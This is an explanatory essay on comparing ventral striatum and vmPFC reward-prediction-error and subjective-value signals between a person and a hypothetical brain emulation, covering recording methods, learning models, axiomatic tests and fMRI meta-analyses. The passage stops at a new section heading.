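# Comparing Reward and Value Signals Between a Person and Their Brain Emulation

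## What would be compared, and why the recordings must come first

A whole brain emulation is a computer model of one particular brain that reproduces the brain's outputs by running the same internal processes. In 2008, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom set out a technical roadmap for building one, but nobody has yet emulated a human brain. If someone did, an obvious worry would be whether the emulation still cared about what the person had cared about. It could talk and remember like the person even if its motives, meaning its standing dispositions to want, pursue or avoid things, had shifted.

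Brain signals might provide part of a check. Two regions of the human brain, the ventral striatum and the ventromedial prefrontal cortex (vmPFC), change their activity when a person receives a reward or judges what something is worth. Neuroscientists can measure those changes in living people, so they could measure them in the person whose brain will supply the data for the emulation (the original), work out what the same measurements would look like in the emulation, and compare the two.

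The recordings must come first because mapping a brain's wiring down to the synapse, the junction where one neuron passes signals to another, destroys the brain. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual procedure. Technicians fix the brain chemically after death, remove it and cut it into sections often only tens of nanometres thick. Electron microscopes image the sections, software traces each neuron from one section to the next, and people correct the software's mistakes. By then there is no neural firing or blood flow left to record. The finished map shows which neurons connect, but not how strongly the striatum responded when the person won money or lost an argument.

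While the person is alive, researchers have to record anything they will want to compare with the emulation. These recordings are the baseline, and they permanently limit what the test can cover. An emulation could repeat a gambling task ten thousand times, but once the person has died, researchers could not collect their responses to a task the planners had forgotten.

### Simulation, emulation and the limits of behaviour

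Zanichelli and colleagues follow Sandberg and Bostrom in distinguishing simulation from emulation. A simulation matches a system's outputs, given the same inputs and starting conditions, but does not necessarily reproduce their internal causes. An emulation matches the outputs because it implements the same internal causal dynamics at a chosen level of biophysical detail, which might be whole neurons, parts of neurons, or the molecules inside them. Nobody knows yet which level a faithful human emulation would need.

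Their example is a language model trained on someone's diary. The model could convincingly imitate the person's style and opinions, but a diary contains far less information than the person's brain. If asked about a childhood memory that the diary never mentions, the model would most likely make one up, whereas an emulation would either retrieve the memory or report that there was none.

The same gap could exist for motives. Suppose the diarist often wrote about sailing. The model will write enthusiastically about sailing and, if offered a choice of holidays, will probably choose the sailing trip. But it lacks whatever in the diarist's brain made sailing attractive, so its choices may not match the diarist's when the options are unlike anything in the diary.

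An emulation built from a brain scan would start from much better data than a diary, and its behaviour would still be important evidence. Testers could offer it choices and compare its decisions with the original person's. But they could only try a limited number of situations, and different mechanisms can produce the same behaviour in all of them. Two people may both run every morning, one for pleasure and the other out of fear of heart disease, and an observer who knows only how far they run cannot tell their motives apart. Modellers call a version of this problem parameter degeneracy, in which quite different settings for neurons and synapses can give similar overall activity. Zanichelli and colleagues conclude that behavioural tests alone cannot confirm that an emulation reproduces the brain's underlying mechanisms.

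Tuning a model until its conversation sounded right would not, by itself, give its simulated striatum the right response to an unexpected loss. If the response turned out right anyway, that would be some evidence that the builders had captured more than the conversation. The evidence would be limited because degeneracy affects brain signals too. An fMRI signal sums over many neurons, and more than one arrangement of them could produce the same total.

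### The two regions and dopamine

The ventral striatum lies deep in the brain, near the base of the forebrain, and includes the nucleus accumbens. Neurons in the midbrain send it dopamine. Dopamine is a neuromodulator, a chemical that adjusts how neurons respond to their other inputs and how their connections strengthen or weaken with experience. Activity in the ventral striatum tends to rise when a reward is better than expected and fall when it is worse. Researchers call the difference between the actual and expected reward a reward prediction error.

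The vmPFC is the lower middle part of the frontal lobe, above the eye sockets. Activity there often tracks subjective value, meaning how much an option is worth to the person choosing, whether the option is a snack or a sum of money.

These two regions are attractive to study because researchers already know roughly what to look for in them and can set up tasks that produce it. Neither region contains a person's motives in any simple sense. Wanting to see an old friend, for example, draws on memory, language and a lot else.

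### What fMRI and electrodes measure

Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) is the main way of recording from these regions without surgery. Active neurons use oxygen, the body sends extra blood to replace it, and the scanner detects the change in blood oxygen, called the BOLD signal. The scanner divides the brain into small blocks, or voxels, usually a few millimetres across. Even a voxel of one cubic millimetre pools tens of thousands of neurons, according to Zanichelli and colleagues, and larger ones pool hundreds of thousands. Specially built 7-tesla scanners have reached a resolution of 0.56 millimetres across the whole brain.

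Timing is the harder limit for fMRI. A scanner may take an image every one to three seconds, but the blood response takes about ten seconds to rise and fall, so more than twenty spoken words can influence a single image. A burst of dopamine activity lasts only a fraction of a second. fMRI measures a change in blood oxygen that dopamine may have helped cause, not dopamine itself. Its advantage is that one session covers the whole brain, including the ventral striatum and the vmPFC, and a volunteer can return for more sessions. Public datasets usually contain no more than 10 to 20 hours per person, though the most intensive have reached 200.

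Intracranial recording has the opposite strengths. Surgeons place electrodes inside the skull, nearly always in patients who already need an operation, and the electrodes can record single neurons firing with millisecond precision. The samples are tiny. In one study that Zanichelli and colleagues review, researchers used Neuropixels probes, thin silicon needles with hundreds of recording sites, during operations on eight patients. They isolated 596 neurons in total and at most about 100 at once, in recordings that typically lasted 10 to 20 minutes. Utah arrays, small grids of stiff electrodes, can work for years, but they typically pick out well under 150 neurons and sample a flat layer of cortex, so they are little help with a structure as deep as the accumbens. Surgeons reach the accumbens only when treatment gives them a reason to. Some research groups have also used implanted electrodes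 as chemical sensors to estimate dopamine levels.

Animal researchers have better tools, such as neurons engineered to glow when active or when a particular chemical reaches them, but these require genetic changes that rule them out in people for now. Zanichelli and colleagues think it will never be possible to record every neuron in a living human brain. A baseline would therefore always be partial, either blurred across the whole brain or sharp at a few points, and a careful planner would want some of each.

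### Where human emulation stands in late 2026

When Zanichelli and colleagues published in September 2025, the largest piece of human brain mapped at synaptic resolution was about one cubic millimetre of temporal cortex, roughly 0.00007% of a brain. Surgeons had removed it while treating a patient for epilepsy. Imaging it produced 1.4 petabytes of data. Software found about 16,000 cells and 150 million synapses in the sample, and human experts had fully checked 104 of the neurons. At the speeds of the time, imaging a whole human brain within ten years would have required around 30,000 electron microscopes running in parallel.

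Mapping is only part of the work. Zanichelli and colleagues propose a threshold that they call a minimal brain emulation, the least that a model must include before it counts as an emulation at all. They grade models on seven properties:

- accuracy of the wiring
- share of the brain's neurons included
- variety of cell types
- plasticity, meaning connections that change with experience
- detail within each neuron
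- neuromodulation
- time resolution

The wiring scale, for instance, runs from random connections up to a complete map with verified synapses. A model could clear the threshold and still be a poor copy, because faithfulness is measured separately. Comparing reward signals would be one way to measure it. A model's outputs are also graded, including how much of a personality it shows, but there is no separate scale for motives. Whether a personality would survive is outside the scope of the work.

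Schons's *Building Brains on a Computer* gives a shorter list of requirements: a wiring diagram, certain non-neuronal cells and modulatory systems such as hormones, accurate neural activity, and wiring that changes with use. No existing model of any brain has all of them.

Zanichelli and colleagues find that modellers still largely leave out neuromodulation, the gap that matters most for reward signals. In 2024 Philip Shiu and colleagues built a model from the fruit fly's wiring map that got 91% of 164 experimental predictions right, mostly about feeding and grooming, even though it treats dopamine neurons as simply exciting their neighbours. That was evidently good enough to predict when a fly extends its proboscis, but a human model built the same way would lack much of what dopamine does in learning from reward, which is a large part of what the comparison is about.

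Simulations as large as a human brain exist, but their neuron counts can give the wrong impression. *CerebroSim* (Feng, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) reports running 86 billion neurons and 100 trillion synapses, roughly the human number, on a Chinese supercomputer. The simulation sets the number of neurons in each voxel from the volume of grey matter on an MRI scan. It takes the probabilities of connection between voxels from diffusion imaging, a kind of MRI that follows the movement of water along nerve fibres, and then generates individual synapses pseudo-randomly to fit those probabilities. It can avoid storing the synapses by recomputing a neuron's targets from a seed number each time the neuron fires, which always gives the same answer. This saves a great deal of memory, but it works because the synapses follow from a rule, whereas synapses measured in a real brain would have to be stored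 individually.

CerebroSim is human in scale but does not model a particular person. Feng and colleagues do not identify whose scans they used or present the result as a copy of anyone. The model's synapses are also static, so it cannot learn from a reward as a brain does.

Other projects fall short in different ways. *Multi-scale spiking network model of human cerebral cortex* (2025) combines atlases, diffusion imaging and microscopy from many sources into a model of 3.47 million neurons. Futurism's *Computer Brain* describes a plan to run a network with as many neurons as the whole human cortex, about 20 billion, on the JUPITER supercomputer. *Simulation and assimilation of the digital human brain* (Lu, Du and colleagues, 2022) started from scans of one man, the paper's corresponding author, but here too the scans supplied only probabilities of connection.

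A newer approach does not map the brain's wiring. Stanford University announced in November 2026 that it would train an AI model on about 14,000 hours of brain imaging from roughly 100 people, as The Transmitter's *Stanford initiative aims to build digital twin of human* (2026) reports. At about 140 hours per person, the recordings would make a very rich baseline. The "digital twin" would probably count as a simulation on the definition above, since it would learn to reproduce recorded signals without a map of the circuits behind them. If it matched someone's reward signals, that would most likely be because its makers had trained it to.

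Schons thinks it plausible that today's readers will live to see a human brain running on a computer, in decades rather than years. Until then, the comparison is only a proposed experiment, and the available evidence is about its separate parts.

### From a recording to a motive

Four steps lead from a brain recording to a conclusion about motives.

1. The baseline. Researchers record the original's reward and value signals before the scan. The recordings have to capture something lasting about the person, and not just how hungry or bored they were that afternoon.

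2. The synthetic signal. An emulation has no blood for a scanner to measure and no tissue to put an electrode in. Its operators need a forward model, a set of equations that turns simulated neural activity into the signal that an instrument would have recorded. Feng and colleagues acknowledge an apparent mismatch between what spiking simulations produce and what fMRI shows, and they expect better models of blood flow to help close it. Until that happens, a strange-looking synthetic signal could mean a fault in the emulation or a fault in the equations.

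3. The match. Someone has to decide how close is close enough. The same person scanned twice does not give identical results, so the emulation should not have to agree with the original better than the original agrees with themselves. It should, however, resemble the original more than it resembles a stranger. The test also needs recordings that played no part in building or adjusting the model.

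4. The preserved motive. Even an excellent match is a match between signals, and getting from there to what someone wants takes a further argument, partly philosophical. If the original's striatum responded strongly to winning money and the emulation's does the same, the emulation has probably kept some of the original's sensitivity to money. The original may have wanted the money for a daughter's education. Nothing in the size of that response would reveal whether the emulation still does.

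## Reward prediction errors as a signal to compare

The ventral striatum responds to the difference between the reward a person receives and the reward they expected, so its activity reflects what they have learned and how fast they learn. An emulation could get either of these wrong.

### From expectation to error

Researchers usually write the reward prediction error as δ, the Greek letter delta. If r is the reward received and V is the reward expected, then

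δ = r − V

In 1972 Robert Rescorla and Allan Wagner proposed a simple rule for how expectations change. After each trial, the learner corrects the old expectation by a fixed fraction of the error:

new V = V + αδ

The fraction α is the learning rate. A learner with a rate of 0 never changes their expectation, and one with a rate of 1 expects whatever happened last time.

The Rescorla-Wagner rule treats a trial as a single event, but real trials have parts. A cue appears, the person waits, and the reward comes or fails to come. Temporal-difference learning extends the rule to every moment within the trial:

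δ(t) = r(t) + γV(t + 1) − V(t)

V(t) now stands for all the reward that the learner expects from moment t onwards, and γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. An error can now arise without any reward, because the learner's expectation of future reward has risen or fallen. *An association between prediction errors and risk-seeking* describes a task with four stimuli. Before any of them appear, a participant can only predict the average across all the options that might come up. The prediction moves to 60 points if both options on the screen are good and to 40 if both are poor. If the earlier average was 50, seeing the options is enough to produce an error of +10 or −10.

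Dopamine neurons in monkeys show the same shift from reward to cue. The Transmitter's *Reconstructing dopamine’s link to reward* describes the classic 1997 experiment, in which monkeys learned that a light predicted juice. At first the neurons fired more when the juice arrived. After training they fired more at the light, and if no juice followed, their firing dipped.

Nearly everyone shows this general pattern, so an emulation that reproduced only the pattern would have a working human reward system, but not necessarily the original person's. Individual differences enter the equations in three places: the learning rate, the starting expectation for a new task, and reward sensitivity, which scales r by how much a given reward matters to the person. Reward sensitivity is the closest of these to a motive. The other two also matter, because an emulation that learned at a different rate, for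 example, could have the same experiences as the original and come to want different things.

### Comparing learning rates across two instruments

Suppose two people see a new symbol that is followed by a reward of 1 three times in a row and then by no reward. Both start by expecting 0, but one has a learning rate of 0.2 and the other 0.5.

| Trial | Error, rate 0.2 | Expectation afterwards | Error, rate 0.5 | Expectation afterwards |
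|---|---|---|---|---|
| First win | 1.000 | 0.200 | 1.000 | 0.500 |
| Second win | 0.800 | 0.360 | 0.500 | 0.750 |
| Third win | 0.640 | 0.488 | 0.250 | 0.875 |
| No reward | −0.488 | 0.390 | −0.875 | 0.438 |

The faster learner is more disappointed at the end because they had come to expect more. CerebroSim's synapses are static, so it would probably respond to the third win much as it did to the first.

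No instrument reads out δ directly. A scanner gives a percentage change in blood oxygen, and a forward model's output might be on a different scale. But suppose the measured response y is a linear function of the error, y = gδ + b, where g is the instrument's unknown gain and b is the signal when there is no error. Subtract the baseline b from each response, then divide the response to the missing reward by the response to the first win:

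(y₄ − b) / (y₁ − b) = gδ₄ / gδ₁ = δ₄ / δ₁

Dividing the second response by the first cancels the gain. If the original has a learning rate of 0.2 and the scanner has a gain of 3, the two responses are 3 and −1.464. If the synthetic signal has a gain of 0.7, a faithful emulation gives 0.7 and about −0.342. The ratio is −0.488 in both cases. An emulation with a learning rate of 0.5 would give a ratio of −0.875, whatever its gain.

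The ratio also depends on the starting expectation. A person with a learning rate of 0.2 who began by expecting 0.5 would have a first error of 0.5 and would expect 0.744 after three wins, which makes the ratio about −1.49. Researchers can use the responses to the wins to separate the effect of the learning rate from that of the starting expectation, because each win's error is (1 − α) times the one before, wherever the person started. The second response divided by the first is therefore 0.8 for the slow learner and 0.5 for the fast one. Once researchers know α, they can use the response to the missing reward to work out the starting expectation as a fraction of what the reward is worth to that person.

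Reward sensitivity cancels along with the gain, because someone who cared twice as much about money would produce the same readings as someone whose scanner had twice the gain. To measure sensitivity, researchers would need at least two kinds of reward in the same session, such as money and praise from a friend. If the person expected neither, the ratio of the first responses to the two rewards would show how much one counts relative to the other.

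All this assumes that the gain stays constant and that the response is linear on both sides of zero. Linearity is doubtful for losses because dopamine neurons fire slowly at rest, which leaves them less room to slow down than to speed up. A large disappointment may therefore look smaller than it was. Comparing wins only with wins avoids that problem. Noise is harder to avoid. The fMRI response to a single trial is far too noisy for this arithmetic, so researchers would have to average over many new symbols, and even the averages may not be stable from one day to the next.

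### The axiomatic test

The economists Caplin and Dean pointed out in *The Neuroeconomic Theory of Learning* (2007) that reading a larger dopamine response as a proportionally larger difference in reward requires strong assumptions. They proposed a test that doesn't need those assumptions.

They started from the problem that nobody can observe r or V, so researchers normally have to assume what a reward is worth and how expectations form before they can calculate errors. Dean (2010), in *Axiomatic Models in Economics and Neuroscience*, gives the example of a 2003 experiment by John O'Doherty and colleagues, who took r from people's ratings of fruit juice and V from a temporal-difference model. The resulting errors correlated with activity in the ventral striatum. A failure to correlate would have ruled out only that set of assumptions. A correlation is also hard to interpret, because different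 models can make similar predictions. *Policy Adjustment in a Dynamic Economic Game* estimated prediction errors with two different rules for how people turn values into choices, and both sets of errors correlated with activity in the ventral striatum.

Caplin and Dean asked instead what every prediction-error signal must have in common, whatever the rewards and expectations happen to be. Let S(z, p) be the signal when a person receives prize z from lottery p. For S to be a prediction error, it must rise with the worth of the prize, fall with the expected worth of the lottery, and take the same value whenever people get exactly what they expected. That leads to three axioms:

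1. **Coherent prize dominance.** If prize z gives a larger signal than prize w when both come from lottery p, it also does so when both come from lottery q. In symbols, S(z, p) > S(w, p) implies S(z, q) > S(w, q).
2. **Coherent lottery dominance.** If prize z gives a larger signal from lottery p than from lottery q, so does prize w. In symbols, S(z, p) > S(z, q) implies S(w, p) > S(w, q).
3. **No surprise equivalence.** All prizes that the person was certain to get give the same signal. In symbols, S(z, e_z) = S(w, e_w), where e_z is the lottery that always pays z.

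With only two prizes, a signal satisfies the axioms if and only if it is a prediction error for some choice of rewards and expectations. With more prizes the axioms are still necessary, but Caplin and Dean had to add continuity conditions to make them sufficient.

Rutledge, Dean and colleagues (2010) applied the test to fMRI data in *Testing the reward prediction error hypothesis with an axiomatic model*. In Dean's account of the experiment, twelve people each spent three hours in the scanner playing lotteries in which they could win or lose $5. The chance of winning was 0, 25, 50, 75 or 100%. The 0% and 100% lotteries each had only one possible outcome, so there were eight possible combinations of prize and lottery. The researchers estimated the nucleus accumbens response to each combination from 2,975 trials. When the responses are plotted against the chance of winning, the axioms require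 that the lines for wins and losses never cross and that they slope the same way. The axioms also require that a certain win and a certain loss give equal signals.

The nucleus accumbens passed all three tests. The anterior insula, a fold of cortex beneath the side of the brain, failed, so its activity can't be a prediction error, however rewards and expectations are defined. Rutledge and colleagues suggest that it may respond to something related to salience, roughly how strongly an outcome draws attention.

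Passing means only that the data did not contradict the axioms, and very noisy data might pass too. *Dopamine and Reward Prediction Error* (Caplin, 2010) reports that the analysis also pooled the trials as if they had all come from one person. The result does not show that each participant would have passed alone. Caplin adds that the accumbens response may combine two signals that differ in timing and size. A comparison between an emulation and its original should therefore cover the whole time course, because averaging over time could hide a fault in one of the signals.

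Operators could run the same test on an emulation. They would give it the lotteries, compute its synthetic accumbens signal and check the axioms within its own data. The axioms only require knowing whether one response is larger than another or equal to it, so the operators would not have to convert the synthetic signal into the scanner's units. They could also restore the emulation to the same saved state before every lottery, so that no trial influenced the next, and repeat each combination until the averages were precise.

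But this version of the test would barely distinguish one person from another. Anyone who likes money, and expects more from better odds, should produce the same order of responses: largest for a win at 25%, smaller for wins at 50% and 75%, then the two certain outcomes together, and then the losses, with the loss at 75% lowest. A more personal test needs prizes that people rank differently. If the original's signal were larger for a concert ticket than for a restaurant meal from the same lottery, but the emulation's were larger for the meal, no change of units could explain the difference.

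Bucher, Yan and colleagues are developing a theory for inferences of this kind in *Neurally Revealed Preference and Beliefs over Resolving Uncertainty*. They note that a large prediction error can mean that the person valued the reward highly, did not expect it, or both. In their experiment, a wheel of fortune gradually reveals the odds of a prize, and at a random moment participants indicate how much the lottery is worth to them. Among 55 people in a behavioural pilot, these valuations closely followed the odds when the prizes were identical. Scanning was still under way when they presented the project in 2022. A baseline for an emulation would likewise need to record what the original person expected, as well as how their striatum responded.

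Lotteries with stated odds also leave out learning. Dean shows that if expectations are free to change over time, a learning model can explain any responses in the lottery experiment, so researchers must account for past rewards. He proposes that replacing a past prize with a better one should lower the current response, because the person expects more, and that the effect should be smaller the longer ago the prize was received. Under the Rescorla-Wagner rule, a learner with a learning rate of 0.2 gives the last three rewards weights of 0.2, 0.16 and 0.128, starting with the most recent, while a learner with a rate of 0.5 gives them weights of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.125. Operators could actually make such a replacement for an emulation, though never for the original person, by rerunning a session with one outcome changed.

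### Outcome, surprise and salience

Because the prediction error δ equals the reward r minus the expected value V, a region that responded only to r would tend to correlate with δ. A region that responded to anything unexpected would also look like a prediction-error region in a task where all the surprises were pleasant. Researchers can tell these signals apart by varying the outcome and the expectation separately.

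| Signal | Unexpected win | Certain win | Certain loss | Unexpected loss | Axioms it breaks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction error | Rises | No change | No change | Falls | None |
| Outcome alone | Rises | Rises | Falls | Falls | Third |
| Surprise alone | Rises | No change | No change | Rises | First and second |
| Salience, from both importance and surprise | Rises most | Rises | Rises | Rises most | First and second |

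*The Anterior Insula Processes a Time-Resolved Subjective Risk Prediction Error* (2025) used such a design with pleasant and unpleasant liquids. The anterior insula responded more strongly to a pleasant liquid when the chance of getting it had been 50% than when it had been certain. It also responded more strongly when the liquid failed to arrive after a 50% chance than after no chance. A reward prediction error would have been higher in the first comparison but lower in the second. Unpleasant liquids gave the same result, so the insula was responding to surprise, whether good or bad.

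A task also needs neutral outcomes to separate salience from surprise. A guaranteed win and a guaranteed blank screen are equally unsurprising, but the win is more salient.

Learning tasks don't tell participants the odds, so researchers have to estimate what each participant expected. *The control of tonic pain by active relief learning* sorted trials first by whether the participant got relief from pain and then by how much relief they expected, as calculated by a temporal-difference model. This sorting shows the effect of expectation with the outcome held constant, but the test again depends on a particular learning model.

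### Evidence from the ventral striatum

*Meta-analysis of human prediction error for incentives, perception, cognition, and action* (Corlett, Mollick and Kober, 2022) pooled fMRI results from 263 papers with 6,454 participants. It found prediction-error responses in the ventral striatum and many other regions. Studies found the ventral striatum responses more consistently for money and points than for rewards such as juice. They also found them more consistently for signed errors, which distinguish better from worse than expected, than for unsigned errors, which measure only the size of the surprise.

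The separation was incomplete, since unsigned errors and unexpected sights with no reward attached also activated the ventral striatum. A baseline task would therefore still need controls for surprise, even with a recording from the right place. Many of the studies had examined only the striatum and midbrain, which could have exaggerated those regions' importance, but studies that searched the whole brain also found activity in the striatum. The pooling method counts how often studies report activity near a given point, so it provides good evidence of where prediction errors generally appear in people but doesn't measure how large they are in any one person.

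Some experiments do fit a learning rate to each participant. Dabas, Bruckner and colleagues (2025), in *Learning from imagined experiences via an endogenous prediction error*, asked 49 people to choose repeatedly between acquaintances they felt neutral about and imagine meeting the one they chose. The scenario they were given to imagine was pleasant 80% of the time for some acquaintances and 30% for others. Participants rated how pleasant each imagined meeting was, and the researchers used the rating as r in a Rescorla-Wagner model. The model's prediction errors correlated with activity in the ventral striatum (t = 5.66), and participants came to like the acquaintances in the 80% group more.

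This task is closer to everyday attachments than a $5 lottery is, and an emulation could repeat it with the original's own acquaintances. But the t value shows only that the average effect across 49 people was above zero. Dabas and colleagues did not test whether a participant's striatal signal predicted that participant's learning rate, as it would need to for checking an emulation.

The ventral striatum may also not signal some prediction errors about pain. *Different brain systems support learning from received and avoided pain* (2022) refers to an earlier axiomatic analysis by the same group, which found a general signal for worse-than-expected outcomes in the periaqueductal grey, in the midbrain. A baseline limited to the accumbens, part of the ventral striatum, could miss a change in what the person most wanted to avoid.

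### The dispute over dopamine

Neuroscientists disagree about whether dopamine carries a reward prediction error. Most of the new evidence comes from mice. When Ben Engelhard, Nathaniel Daw and colleagues recorded midbrain dopamine neurons in mice navigating a virtual maze, some neurons responded to visual cues and others to movement, which the classic model could not explain. Daw's group has since proposed that each neuron calculates errors about a narrow part of the world and that only the whole population carries the full signal. If so, electrodes that sampled a handful of neurons could miss a prediction error.

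Vijay Namboodiri's group has proposed an alternative model, ANCCR, in which dopamine marks an event as important enough for the animal to look back for its cause. The classic model predicts that the dopamine response to an unexpected sugar reward will shrink with repetition, while ANCCR predicts that it will grow, and the group found that it grew. Namboodiri also argues that the prediction-error theory is flexible enough to fit almost any data. Joe Paton, who defends the theory, told The Transmitter that most of the group's results fit some version of it, and that refuting one version does not refute them all. The axiomatic test is useful because a signal that fails it, like the anterior insula's, counts against every version.

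If the theory turned out to be wrong, researchers could still compare how the original and the emulation responded to the same events. But a ratio of 0.8 between the responses to the second win and the first would no longer mean a learning rate of 0.2. The dispute also matters to the emulation's builders. If they wrote the textbook equation into the simulated dopamine system, instead of letting the signal arise from a simulation of the person's own circuits, the emulation would match the original only where the equation was right.

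## Common-currency value signals as a signal to compare

Someone choosing between a concert and a restaurant has to compare two things that have little in common. A popular explanation of how people do this is that the brain puts both on one scale of subjective value, much as prices put bread and train tickets on one scale of money. Researchers call brain activity that rises with subjective value across different kinds of goods a common-currency signal. A prediction error depends on both what a reward is worth and what the person expected, so a signal for worth alone would more closely reflect what the person wants.

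### Measuring what something is worth to a person

Before researchers can look for subjective value in the brain, they have to quantify it from behaviour. The simplest way is to ask participants for ratings, but participants lose nothing by rating carelessly.

Choices are more demanding. A participant chooses between many pairs of items, and the researchers look for the set of values that makes those choices most likely. They usually assume that the chance of choosing item A over item B is

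P(A) = 1 / (1 + e^(−k(V_A − V_B)))

where V_A and V_B are the two values and k describes how reliably the person picks the better item. Choices reveal only the product of k and the gap between the values, so a person with strong preferences who chooses erratically looks the same as a person with mild preferences who chooses carefully.

Bids give a value in money. Newton-Fenner, Hewitt and colleagues (2023), in *Economic value in the Brain*, explain the usual method, the Becker-DeGroot-Marschak auction. The participant bids for an item, and a computer then draws a random price. If the bid is at least as high as the price, the participant buys the item and pays the price, not the bid. Otherwise nothing happens. Suppose the item is worth v to the participant, the bid is b, and the price is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and M. The participant's average gain is then

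(vb − b²/2) / M

which is largest when b = v, so honesty pays best. For a snack worth $2 and prices up to $4, an honest bid gains 50 cents on average, while a bid of $1 or $3 gains 37.5 cents. The incentive is weak close to the truth, however, because a bid of $2.20 costs the participant only half a cent.

Different methods of measuring value give different answers. Kim, Hellrung and colleagues (2024), in *Neural Representation of Valenced and Generic Probability and Uncertainty*, asked people to rate drops of various liquids and to bid physical effort, by squeezing a hand grip, to get or avoid another drop. Ratings and bids correlated at 0.66, so each accounted for less than half of the variance in the other. Newton-Fenner and colleagues stress that liking something is different from wanting it enough to give something up or work for it. Bids measure wanting, so they are probably better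 for checking an emulation's motives.

### The value regression

Suppose a participant in a scanner sees item j at time tⱼ, and the item's value to them is vⱼ. The standard analysis describes the BOLD signal y in one voxel as

y(t) = β₀ + β₁ Σ h(t − tⱼ) + β₂ Σ (vⱼ − v̄) h(t − tⱼ) + ε(t)

Here h is the slow rise and fall of the blood response to a brief event, v̄ is the average value of all the items, and ε is noise. Real analyses add terms for head movement and other nuisances. β₀ is the signal when nothing is on the screen, and β₁ is the average response to seeing an item. The slope, β₂, is how much the response grows for each extra unit of value.

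As is usual, *Neural Substrates of Food Valuation and Its Relationship With BMI* estimated a slope at every voxel from each participant's bids for food, averaged the slopes across a region such as the vmPFC, and tested whether the average across participants differed from zero. As in the prediction-error studies, a positive result describes the group average and does not mean that every participant had a clear slope.

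A slope also reveals nothing about a person's tastes, because the researchers put the person's own values into the equation. Imagine an emulation that has the original's preferences exactly backwards:

| Item | Value to original | Original's response | Value to emulation | Emulation's response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sailing trip | 4 | 0.65% | 1 | 0.35% |
| Concert ticket | 3 | 0.55% | 2 | 0.45% |
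| Restaurant meal | 2 | 0.45% | 3 | 0.55% |
| New coat | 1 | 0.35% | 4 | 0.65% |

Both slopes are 0.1% per unit of value, so a test that compared them would pass this emulation. Researchers could catch the fault by using the original's values in the regression for the emulation's signal, which would give a slope of −0.1%. They could also correlate the two columns of responses item by item, without using the values. The correlation here is −1, and it would still be −1 if the forward model had the wrong gain.

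The size of a slope also depends on the scanning method. *Multi-band FMRI compromises detection of mesolimbic reward responses* (Srirangarajan, Mortazavi and colleagues, 2021) compared ordinary scans with faster multi-band scans, which image several slices of the brain at once. Across 44 studies, the nucleus accumbens response to a possible gain averaged 2.39 standard deviations with ordinary scanning and 0.64 with multi-band scanning. When 12 people did the same task under both methods, the researchers found that extra noise could explain the drop. A forward model would have to reproduce the noise of the particular scan as well as the blood response, or the comparison would have to avoid measures that divide by noise.

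Small samples add another difficulty, because one outlier can change the group result and the person being emulated might be such an outlier. *Mesolimbic dopamine D2 receptors and neural representations of subjective value* reports a value effect in 21 people that became stronger and more extensive in the vmPFC when the researchers excluded one outlier.

Researchers also need to agree on which value to put in the equation. Zheng, Ma and colleagues (2026) point out in *Subjective Values in Decision-Making Under Uncertainty* that "subjective value" can mean the worth of a single outcome, the worth of an option once its odds are included, or the difference in value between two options. A vmPFC slope for the value of a snack is a different measurement from a slope for the difference in value between two snacks, even when two papers give them the same name.

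### Where fMRI studies find value signals

Bartra, McGuire and Kable (2013), in *The valuation system*, combined the results of 206 fMRI studies, which had 3,857 participants in total. They counted how many studies reported activity within 10 millimetres of each point in the brain. Of the 200 studies that found activity rising with value, 42% reported it near the peak in the left striatum and 23.5% near the peak in the vmPFC.

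Studies reported activity somewhere in the vmPFC more often at the moment of decision (22 of 27 studies) than at the moment when people received an outcome (72 of 140). The striatum showed no significant difference between the two moments. A baseline for the vmPFC should therefore include tasks in which the person weighs options, not only tasks in which they win or lose.

Bartra and colleagues then looked for brain areas that passed five tests at once. Activity had to rise with value more often than it fell, and it had to rise at the decision, at the outcome, for money, and for rewards that people enjoy directly, such as juice or music. Only two clusters passed, one in the ventral striatum and one in the vmPFC. In 2014, John Clithero and Antonio Rangel published a second large meta-analysis that identified the same two regions and the posterior cingulate cortex, which lies towards the back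 of the brain's midline. Caltech distributes a map of where the two analyses agree, which covers all three regions.

Newton-Fenner and colleagues included only studies that used the auction, because they worried that earlier syntheses had mixed wanting with the pleasure of receiving things. Of the 24 included studies (731 participants), 17 contributed to a cluster in the vmPFC, but only 5 contributed to the cluster in the left ventral striatum and 4 to the one in the right. The vmPFC is therefore a more dependable place than the ventral striatum to look for value measured as willingness to pay.

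Like the meta-analysis of prediction errors, these syntheses do not measure how large the signal is. The median study in Bartra and colleagues' collection had only 17 participants. Bartra and colleagues also left out physical pain and drugs, so their map may not apply to some of people's strongest motives.

### One scale for food, money and goods

A region could respond to both food and money and still use a different scale for each. On a common scale, a dollar's worth of food adds as much to the response as a dollar's worth of anything else, so the regression slopes for food and money must be equal. As with prediction errors, dividing one slope by the other cancels the instrument's gain.

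Vikram Chib and colleagues ran a cross-category experiment in 2009. According to Newton-Fenner and colleagues, 32 people took part and placed their bids outside the scanner. *Mapping the Neural Basis of Neuroeconomics with Functional Magnetic Resonance Imaging* lists the goods as money, trinkets and snacks, and notes that participants valued the three categories about equally. Chib and colleagues mapped the value signal for each category separately and found that the maps overlapped in a region of the vmPFC. This is good evidence that the brain represents the value of different goods in the same place, but showing that it uses the same scale for them requires a further comparison.

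In 2011, Dino Levy and Paul Glimcher asked hungry and thirsty people to make risky choices for money, food and water. Parts of both the vmPFC and the striatum tracked the value of money and of food, but only the vmPFC clearly tracked both on the same scale. The hypothalamus, which helps to control hunger, mainly tracked the value of food, and the posterior cingulate cortex mainly tracked the value of money.

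*The Measurement of Subjective Value and Its Relation to Contingent Valuation* used four categories of goods and found one value signal in the ventral striatum, the vmPFC and the posterior parietal cortex. The signal remained when the researchers left out any one category, so no single category produced the whole effect.

According to Newton-Fenner and colleagues, a 2013 experiment by Daniel McNamee and colleagues with 13 participants found a value code in the medial prefrontal cortex that was the same for every category, and codes in the vmPFC and the neighbouring orbitofrontal cortex that depended on the category. The category-dependent codes could be useful for checking an emulation. On a perfectly common scale, a concert ticket and a coat that are each worth $40 to the person choosing produce the same response, so the signal alone cannot distinguish a music lover from someone who feels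 the cold. Researchers would have to tell them apart by showing many items and recording which ones raised the signal.

### Predicting choices from passive viewing

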